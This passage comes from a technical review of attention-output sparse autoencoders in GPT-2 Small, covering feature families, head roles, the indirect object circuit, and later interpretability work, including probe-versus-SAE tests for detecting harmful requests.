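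The test also detects only exact repeats. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) described "fuzzy" induction heads in Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 3.5. One matched the sound of "gleam" with an earlier "dream" and copied the line break that had followed it. Others matched words across languages, or "aunt" with "uncle". They found this looser matching more in later layers. Some of the 41 layer 6 features that failed the test could be fuzzy, or could reflect other functions of head 6.9.

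### The new families in GPT-2 Small

The table describes the five new families. The head in the last column is the one that stands out in the features' decoder weights.

| Family | Layer | When active | Earlier token picked out by DFA | Effect on predictions | Main head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | 3 | on a repeated token | the previous copy of that token | none reported | 3.0 |
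| Successor | 9 | in sequences of numbers, dates or letters | the previous item or items | raises the next item | 9.1 |
| Name mover | later layers | when a name from the text may come next | earlier copies of the name | raises that name | 9.9 and 9.6 |
| Suppression | 10 | after a particular token has appeared | earlier copies of that token | lowers that token | 10.7 |
| N-gram | 9 | in phrases like "two and a" | none reported | raises "half" | 9.1 |

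Duplicate token features are easy to confuse with induction features because both are active on repeated tokens. DFA distinguishes them by showing where their information comes from. If "black" appears twice, an induction feature gets its information from the token after the first "black", while a duplicate token feature gets it from the first "black" itself, as known duplicate token heads do. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) traced how GPT-2 Small completes "John and Mary went to the store, John gave a bottle to" with "Mary", a task called indirect object identification (IOI). The model's duplicate token heads detect that "John" has appeared before and pass on the position of the repeat. Later heads use this to avoid predicting "John", so a duplicate token feature can be useful without itself making any particular token more likely.

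Name mover heads do the last step of the task by attending to the remaining name and copying it to the output. "Attention SAEs Scale to GPT-2 Small" reports a relatively large number of name mover features among the first 30 in the later layers, and suggests that copying names might explain a surprisingly large part of what late attention does. But the number of features is a poor measure of that, because a dictionary could have separate features for "James" and hundreds of other names, each rarely active. A better measure would require removing all the name mover features together and measuring the change in loss.

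The comparison for successor features comes from *Successor Heads* (2023). Gould, Ong and colleagues passed tokens from ordered sequences through a head's weights and checked whether the next item, such as "Tuesday" for "Monday", scored higher than the other items. A head counts as a successor head if this happens for more than half of the tokens. The February report's example is a feature that is active after "16" and predicts "17". On the feature's page on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing SAE features, head 9.1 has 50% of the attribution and no other head has more than 7%. The feature raises the model's score for "17" most, followed by "18".

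The feature may do something slightly broader than adding one. In one of its strongest examples, "aged 16 to 43", the second number is larger than 16 but isn't 17. This would fit what Gould and colleagues found in another model, Pythia-1.4B. Among the cases where that model's successor head contributed more to the correct prediction than any other head, about 43% involved the next item in a sequence, 24% acronyms and 19% some larger item. A match with a successor head therefore doesn't show which of these tasks a feature performs.

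The suppression family has the best-understood counterpart in earlier work. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied head 10.7 of GPT-2 Small on ordinary web text. After "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict "love" again. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its score, which leaves more probability for "war". When they removed everything the head does except this mechanism, it kept 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions. The SAE features match the last part of the process, since earlier copies of a token activate the feature and the feature lowers that token's score. DFA can't show that the model's prediction of the token caused the head to attend to it.

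### Why "two and a half" was a surprise

The authors expected most of these families from earlier research, but not a layer 9 feature that predicts "half" in phrases like "two and a half", an example of an n-gram (a short run of words that often appear together). This prediction seems to require a logical AND, because the current words must be "and a" and a number must come before them. An MLP can do this easily, since a neuron can add up the evidence for both conditions and activate only when the total passes a threshold. Attention, however, is better known for moving information between tokens.

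However, an attention head can produce an AND through where it attends. If the words "and a" make the head attend to a nearby number, it can copy forward a signal that favours "half". Without a number, there is nothing useful to copy. Nobody has shown that this feature works that way, and DFA alone could not show it.

The feature's Neuronpedia page gives head 9.1 44% of the attribution, which the report doesn't mention. The n-gram feature therefore comes largely from the same head as the successor feature. Since that head already uses numbers to predict the next one, it would be a natural place to detect the "two" in "two and a half". This makes the feature easier to explain and is another sign that the head has more than one function.

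The evidence for this feature is weaker than for the others. It raises "half" by 3.11 but also "mares" by 3.07, whereas the successor feature's top predictions are nearly all numbers close to 17. It is active on only about 3 in 100,000 tokens, not far above the report's cut-off for a dead feature. The automatic label on the page, written by the language model GPT-4o-mini, is "instances of the word 'and' used in various contexts". Its label for the successor feature is "references to historical figures and their accomplishments", so anyone searching the SAEs by these labels would miss both features.

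### One feature for every token

If each induction feature means "this particular token is next by induction", a complete family needs one feature per token in the vocabulary, or about 50,000. Most of the GPT-2 Small dictionaries have only about half that many features for everything the layer does. Suppression and duplicate token features could each need a similar number, and the authors warned that finding every feature this way might take an extremely large amount of compute. A smaller dictionary has to represent the missing tokens with combinations of other features, which would make those features harder to interpret.

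The number of features may also make the model seem more complicated than it is. McDougall and colleagues found that for about 85% of GPT-2 Small's vocabulary, when head 10.7 attends to a token, that token is among the ten whose logits the head lowers most. One small set of weights can therefore suppress more than 40,000 tokens. An SAE with a separate suppression feature for each token would describe the results accurately but would not show that they all follow one simple rule.

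### Does agreement with known heads validate the SAEs?

The report says that its feature families corroborate most of the known attention mechanisms in GPT-2 Small, and gives this as a reason for confidence in the method. The evidence gives some support to that view. The training loss contained no information about successor heads or name movers, yet the features for those roles drew most heavily on the heads that other researchers had already identified. Each layer has twelve heads, so any one feature is unlikely to match the right head by chance.

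These features were not a random sample. The report acknowledges that prior ideas about which families would exist made those families easier to spot, and that it probably overrepresents them. It also says that its investigations were shallow and could miss subtleties, and that it probably misses many other behaviours. A fair test would fix a list of known heads in advance and count the failures as well as the successes. For the IOI task, *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) lists, among others, four "S-inhibition" heads in layers 7 and 8, which steer the name movers away from the repeated name. The February report describes no feature family for these heads, but the SAEs might still contain such features, since the report highlights only those that seemed most interesting.

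Even a perfect match would not show that the SAE had found the model's own features, because any direction concentrated in one head's slice of the vector will tend to reflect what that head does. Checking partly random SAEs against the known heads would show how much of the agreement arises this way. The earlier descriptions of the heads may also be incomplete. Luger and colleagues warn that a head's behaviour across ordinary text rarely matches what a narrow task suggests, and the name movers were named for their role in one such task. The match with head 10.7 is more convincing because its description covers ordinary web text.

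The claim that the new families point to "fundamentally different capabilities" in GPT-2 Small is weaker still. The researchers noted that they had not checked all of the roughly 16,000 features in the two-layer model. Their first sample contained 38 live features, and a random sample of that size would miss a family making up 3% of the live features almost a third of the time. They also had an SAE for only one of that model's two attention layers, so some of the "new" families may also exist in the two-layer model.

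## Did the features help to explain attention heads and circuits, as the authors hoped?

*Attention SAEs Scale to GPT-2 Small* describes two goals for its SAEs, which are to study individual attention heads in more detail and to trace circuits (the chains of components that carry out a particular task) feature by feature. The authors were also optimistic about training attention SAEs on even bigger models. A footnote raises the question of how and why features are distributed across heads.

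For projects they probably wouldn't get to, the authors pointed readers to Joseph Bloom's post, *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*. Bloom suggested studying which features tend to be active together, finding redundant features in nearby layers, and looking for cases where a feature's strongest examples are misleading. His two bigger ideas were to work out why a model predicts worse when an SAE's reconstruction replaces its activations, and to look for structure above single features, such as sets of mutually exclusive features for colours. Later posts linking to Bloom's covered reconstruction errors (March 2024) and features that are active together (December 2024). The authors themselves went on to study heads and circuits.

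### Reading every head through its top ten features

In March 2024, Krzyzanowski went through all 144 heads in GPT-2 Small. For each head, the method ranks the layer's features by weight-based head attribution, takes the ten with the highest share in that head, and looks for a common theme. Kissane and colleagues sorted the heads as follows:

| Top ten features | Heads |
|---|---|
| All closely related | 14 |
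| Related, with one or two exceptions | 8 |
| In two clear groups | 4 |
| More mixed | 118 |

The 14 heads in the first row may each have a single role. One of them, head 8.1, seems to copy prepositions from earlier in the text. The other 130 heads are the basis for the claim that about 90% of GPT-2 Small's heads do at least two different things.

The result is stronger evidence that some heads have several roles than that others have only one. If two of a head's top ten features do unrelated things, the head has at least two roles. But ten related features don't rule out a second role further down the list. If 10% of a head's features served a second role, ten features drawn at random would include none of them about 35% of the time, and the top ten could never include them if the main role's features always ranked first. Kissane and colleagues therefore call their figure a lower bound.

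The figure is a lower bound only if the features really are unrelated, which depends on how broadly one defines a role. All ten features of head 5.10 track the context of a text, but some of the contexts are unrelated. Krzyzanowski counted the head as having several roles, but noted that one could also call it a general context head.

Luger and colleagues had the same difficulty with Claude Haiku 3.5 in 2026. One head clearly had three roles: linking the two tokens of a year such as 1776, linking the pieces of long words, and attending from one line break to an earlier one. Another head helped to answer multiple-choice questions, classify sentiment and follow dialogues, using different features each time. This head's key weights map many of those features close together, and the team's best guess was that it has one general role rather than three, which is to find content the model has marked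 as relevant.

### Testing the findings without the SAEs

Kissane and colleagues checked one of the mixed heads directly. The top features of head 10.2 suggested that it both copies digits (as in "Image 2/8 ... Image 5/8") and completes web addresses. They made synthetic text for each task and removed the layer 10 heads one at a time. Removing 10.2 raised the loss most on both tasks. This is good evidence that the head does both, but they didn't repeat the test for the other 129 mixed heads.

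They also looked at why models have so many induction heads that seem to do the same thing. Layer 5 has two, 5.1 and 5.5. The top features of 5.1 were mostly active when at least two tokens in a row matched earlier text. This is called long-prefix induction, where "A B" is followed by "C" because "A B C" appeared before. Head 5.5 seemed to need only one matching token.

To test this, they measured each head's induction score, which is its average attention to the token that induction would predict next. On random repeated tokens, head 5.1's score rose from under 0.3 to over 0.7 when the matching prefix grew to two or more tokens, while head 5.5 already scored about 0.7 with short prefixes. They then took real examples of long-prefix induction and replaced the earlier of the two matching tokens with a random one, so that only one token matched. Head 5.1's score fell from 0.55 to 0.05, but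 head 5.5 still scored 0.43.

This result is the clearest success of the head study, because the idea came from the SAEs and the evidence doesn't depend on them. But it explains only one pair of heads, not why induction heads are so common. Other researchers had already found long-prefix induction in both induction heads of a two-layer model, so the new finding was that the two heads in GPT-2 Small specialise.

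### Why do features spread across heads?

The head study provided little evidence about features that draw on several heads, because the authors deliberately chose features that came mostly from one head. The "Which" feature of the two-layer model had already shown that several heads can contribute to one feature. A possible explanation is attention superposition, in which a layer carries out more attention operations than it has heads, so each operation uses several heads and each head takes part in several operations.

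*Progress on Attention*, a 2025 report by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, tested this on an 18-layer model. They trained multi-token transcoders, which learn features together with how attention moves them between tokens. Normally, each feature can use a mixture of the layer's heads. When they restricted each feature to one head, the transcoder usually needed two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy, and the features looked harder to interpret. They also trained one SAE on the value vectors of two layers, and it needed roughly half as many active features as two separate SAEs. This suggests that features can also spread across layers, which an SAE for a single layer cannot show.

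He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, found that about 25% of the attention units they learned were spread over several of the original heads. They also cite the study of GPT-2's heads as a failure to interpret more than 90% of them, but its claim was that those heads have more than one role. The evidence that features spread across heads is now fairly strong. He and colleagues also ask why induction stays mostly within single heads while other operations spread out, which is still an open question.

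### Tracing the indirect object circuit

The IOI task was a harder test because researchers had already studied it in detail. GPT-2 Small has to end the sentence about John and Mary with "Mary" instead of the repeated name, "John". Before using the SAEs, the authors checked whether their reconstructions preserved this ability. They replaced the attention output with its reconstruction, one layer at a time, and measured the logit difference, the gap between the model's scores for "Mary" and "John".

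The SAEs for layers 1 to 6 left the gap roughly unchanged, while those for layers 0, 7 and 8 reduced it noticeably. Those for layers 9 to 11 increased it, but they also moved the model's predictions as a whole a long way from normal, so the increase isn't evidence of an improvement. The authors suspected that these late SAEs were missing the features that suppress a name, and that features for particular names are too rare to learn well. The name movers and the heads that steer them are in layers 7 to 11, so the authors couldn't trace the whole circuit.

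Loss recovered would have been a poor guide to which SAEs worked. The layer 0 SAE had the highest score, 99%, but still hurt performance on the task. The SAEs for layers 1 and 8 had almost the same score (78% and 76%), but only the layer 1 SAE was usable.

In layer 5, the authors removed one feature at a time at the second "John". Hundreds of features were active there at least once over 100 prompts, but only three reduced the average logit difference by more than 0.2 when removed. All three were active on repeated tokens. Two were active when the earlier copy came before "and", as in "John and Mary", and the third when it came after, as in "Mary and John".

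This suggested an answer to a question that *Interpretability in the Wild* had left open. That paper found that the circuit uses a signal about the position of the repeated name, but did not identify the signal. The new hypothesis was that the model tracks whether the name came before or after "and". All three features came mainly from head 5.5, whose attention pattern would look like ordinary induction in each case, so studying the head alone would probably not have revealed how they differed.

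The authors tested the hypothesis without SAEs by replacing the outputs of attention layers 5 and 6 at the second "John" with outputs from a different prompt. On their scale, 100% is the normal logit difference and 0% is the difference when the two layers' outputs at that position are set to zero.

| Change in the other prompt | Logit difference kept |
|---|---|
| New names, extra text at the start and extra text between the two copies of the name, with the order around "and" unchanged | 93% |
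| Only "and" replaced by "alongside" | 43% |

The first change removes the names' identities and absolute positions and the distance between the two copies, yet it hardly matters. Replacing one word matters much more. Kissane and colleagues repeated the second test with five other replacements, which kept between 29% ("including") and 68% ("plus"). These results strongly support the idea that "and" matters, but they don't quite establish that the signal depends only on "and", because a fair amount survives without the word. Perhaps the model treats "plus" as a weaker "and".

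A debate under Bloom's post shows why a test without SAEs was important. One researcher wrote that an SAE doesn't need to preserve the model's performance on all text to explain a narrow task. Another answered that good reconstruction on a narrow set of prompts proves little, since almost any decomposition can reconstruct a small enough set well, even if it explains nothing about new prompts. Both points seem partly right, and the swapping experiment avoids this problem by testing the hypothesis on the model itself.

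The authors also built a tool that uses recursive DFA to trace circuits on any prompt. It starts with DFA by source token, splits the contributions into residual-stream features using Bloom's SAEs, and then repeats this for earlier attention layers. On "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't", they traced a feature that predicts "he" back to the word "is", and from there to a layer 2 feature for the token after "Dave". But the largest contribution at "is" was the SAE's error term, and most of the next step went through an MLP, where the method has to stop because MLPs are not linear. The trace is therefore plausible, but it is only a small part of the explanation.

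*Attention Output SAEs Improve Circuit Analysis* reports that the SAEs gave novel insights but were "unreliable and far from a silver bullet". It advises researchers to check first whether an SAE destroys the information they want to study. Its claim that SAEs allow discoveries "that prior methods could not make" seems too strong, since nobody gave the same problems to a team without SAEs. Keith Wynroe had independently made similar observations about the IOI circuit, and *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024), which also used SAEs, reported "and" features in the same task at about the same time. This agreement makes the finding more credible, though slightly less novel.

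### Larger models

Attention SAEs did scale, though less smoothly than hoped in the February report. Bloom trained one on layer 6 of Gemma-2B, a Google model about twenty times the size of GPT-2 Small. It had 90 active features per token and recovered 75% of the loss, and the raters judged 66% of its sampled features interpretable. The GPT-2 SAEs usually did better than this with about 20 active features. One layer of one model is weak evidence, and loss recovered is hard to compare between models, but this SAE was clearly less sparse.

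Other groups soon trained attention SAEs on models with 7 billion parameters or more, and Google DeepMind included them in Gemma Scope, its 2024 collection of open SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. Wang and colleagues' work with a million features shows that size is no longer the main obstacle. Circuit analysis grew as well. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning* traced how Gemma 1 2B learns a task from examples in its prompt, and found that attention and MLP layers connect features that detect the task with features that carry it out.

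Anthropic had less encouraging results with attention-output SAEs. Jermyn and colleagues found induction and succession features again and added such SAEs to their circuit diagrams. They called this "moderately useful", but less useful than they had expected, because many of the features were easy to guess from the diagrams they already had.

### Why does a head look where it looks?

Like DFA, attention-output SAEs don't explain why a head attends to one token rather than another, because they decompose only the head's output, which is computed after the attention pattern. For many tasks, where the head attends is the interesting part. When a model answers a multiple-choice question, the hard step is attending to the right option, since copying its letter afterwards is easy.

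A head chooses by comparing a query from the current token with a key from each candidate token. Leaving out a constant scaling factor, the attention score is

$$\text{score} = \mathbf{x}_q^\top W_{QK}\,\mathbf{x}_k \approx \sum_{i,j} a_i\, b_j\,(\mathbf{d}_i^\top W_{QK}\,\mathbf{d}_j),$$

where $\mathbf{x}_q$ and $\mathbf{x}_k$ are the residual streams at the two tokens, $W_{QK}$ is the head's query-key matrix, and $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the activations of features with directions $\mathbf{d}_i$ and $\mathbf{d}_j$. Each term shows how much one pair of features raises or lowers the score. The approximation leaves out the bias and error terms.

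Kissane and colleagues tried a version of this on one path of the IOI circuit. Eight pairs of features explained 62% of the variation in the scores that the path contributed. The pairs reduced attention to the name after "and" when that name was "John", and increased it when "John" had come first and that name was "Mary". So the S-inhibition heads on this path sometimes steer the model towards the right name as well as away from the wrong one.

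Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) developed the idea much further in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt". Some heads attended back to "Sally", partly because it was a name and partly because it was the name of an aunt or uncle. When the researchers reduced the aunt-or-uncle features on the key side of those heads, the model stopped predicting "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names instead. They used SAEs on the residual stream because attention-output SAEs accumulated too much error across layers. Their method explains attention scores, but a head's final attention also depends on how the scores of all the tokens compare, which they still had to inspect by hand.

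He et al. replace the attention layer altogether. Their low-rank sparse attention has thousands of small heads, each of which writes in only one direction, and it keeps only the most active heads at each token. In Pythia-160M, which is similar in size to GPT-2 Small, a layer with 12 heads becomes one with about 6,000, of which 64 are active. Unlike an SAE feature, each small head has its own attention pattern to study. The method rediscovered known types of head, including induction, successor and copy suppression heads. In 24 automated comparisons with SAEs on interpretability, it did better in 6, did worse in 3 and tied in 15.

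The gain is in explaining how information moves rather than in clearer features, and it requires about eight times as many parameters as the original layer. The small heads share query and key weights in groups of 64, because performance dropped when the researchers made those weights much smaller. A head may have a simple output but complicated reasons for attending where it does.

Work on this problem has continued. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) turns interactions between features into readable rules, for example that a particular token earlier in the text makes a certain output more likely. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, a 2026 conference paper, looks for small subspaces in which queries and keys match, but still says the field lacks tools to explain why a model attends to a particular token.

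### Google DeepMind's change of direction

By 2025, some of the people behind the February report had become less hopeful about SAEs in general. In March, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Conmy and Nanda, announced that they were giving lower priority to fundamental SAE research. They had asked whether SAEs could help with the practical task of detecting harmful requests, including ones disguised with jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards).

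They compared SAE features with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations using labelled examples. They expected a classifier based on a few meaningful features to cope better with new kinds of prompt, because it would have less room to learn accidental patterns. The opposite happened:

- The ordinary probe was nearly perfect, even on jailbreaks it had not seen in training.
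- A single SAE feature couldn't fit even the training examples well.
- About 20 features together did well on familiar prompts, but distinctly worse on new ones.
- Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

A probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction also did worse on new prompts than one trained on the original activations, so the SAEs were probably losing relevant information. But the SAEs helped the team notice accidental differences between its datasets, such as prompts ending in brackets.

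Nanda also co-authored a parallel study, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), which tested probes with little data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels and a change in the type of data. SAEs did better on some datasets, but adding them to a set of standard methods gave no consistent improvement. Simple methods could find accidental patterns in the data too.

Sam Marks, who had used SAEs to trace circuits, objected to DeepMind's conclusion. Marks argued that even a perfect SAE might not beat a probe, because the experiment really tests whether classifiers generalise better when they use only a few concepts. In Marks's view, a fairer test would let people use their understanding of the features, for example to remove gender-related features from a classifier when they have no labelled data that isolates gender. Marks had done this in earlier work, but admitted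 that simply deleting gendered words also worked well there, which made the task less impressive.

A reply from the DeepMind side said that the decision rested on several failures, not just this experiment, and that if SAEs were as powerful as people had hoped, good uses should be easier to find. So the disagreement was partly about what SAEs were for. Both sides accepted that SAEs can be useful for exploring data and suggesting hypotheses, as clustering methods are, even if they don't reveal the model's "true" directions.

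The DeepMind experiments don't test attention SAEs directly, and detecting harmful requests is a different problem from explaining a head. The best results from GPT-2 Small also fit the more modest role quite well. For long-prefix induction and "and", researchers got an idea from the features and then tested it by other means.

In 2026, Luger and colleagues similarly combined learned features with attention patterns and custom sentences. One head in Claude Haiku 3.5 seemed to connect places that don't belong together. They wrote 185 sentences that each list five cities as being in one country, although one city is elsewhere. In 98% of these sentences, the country's name attended most to the foreign city. But some of the head's strongest examples in ordinary text weren't about places.
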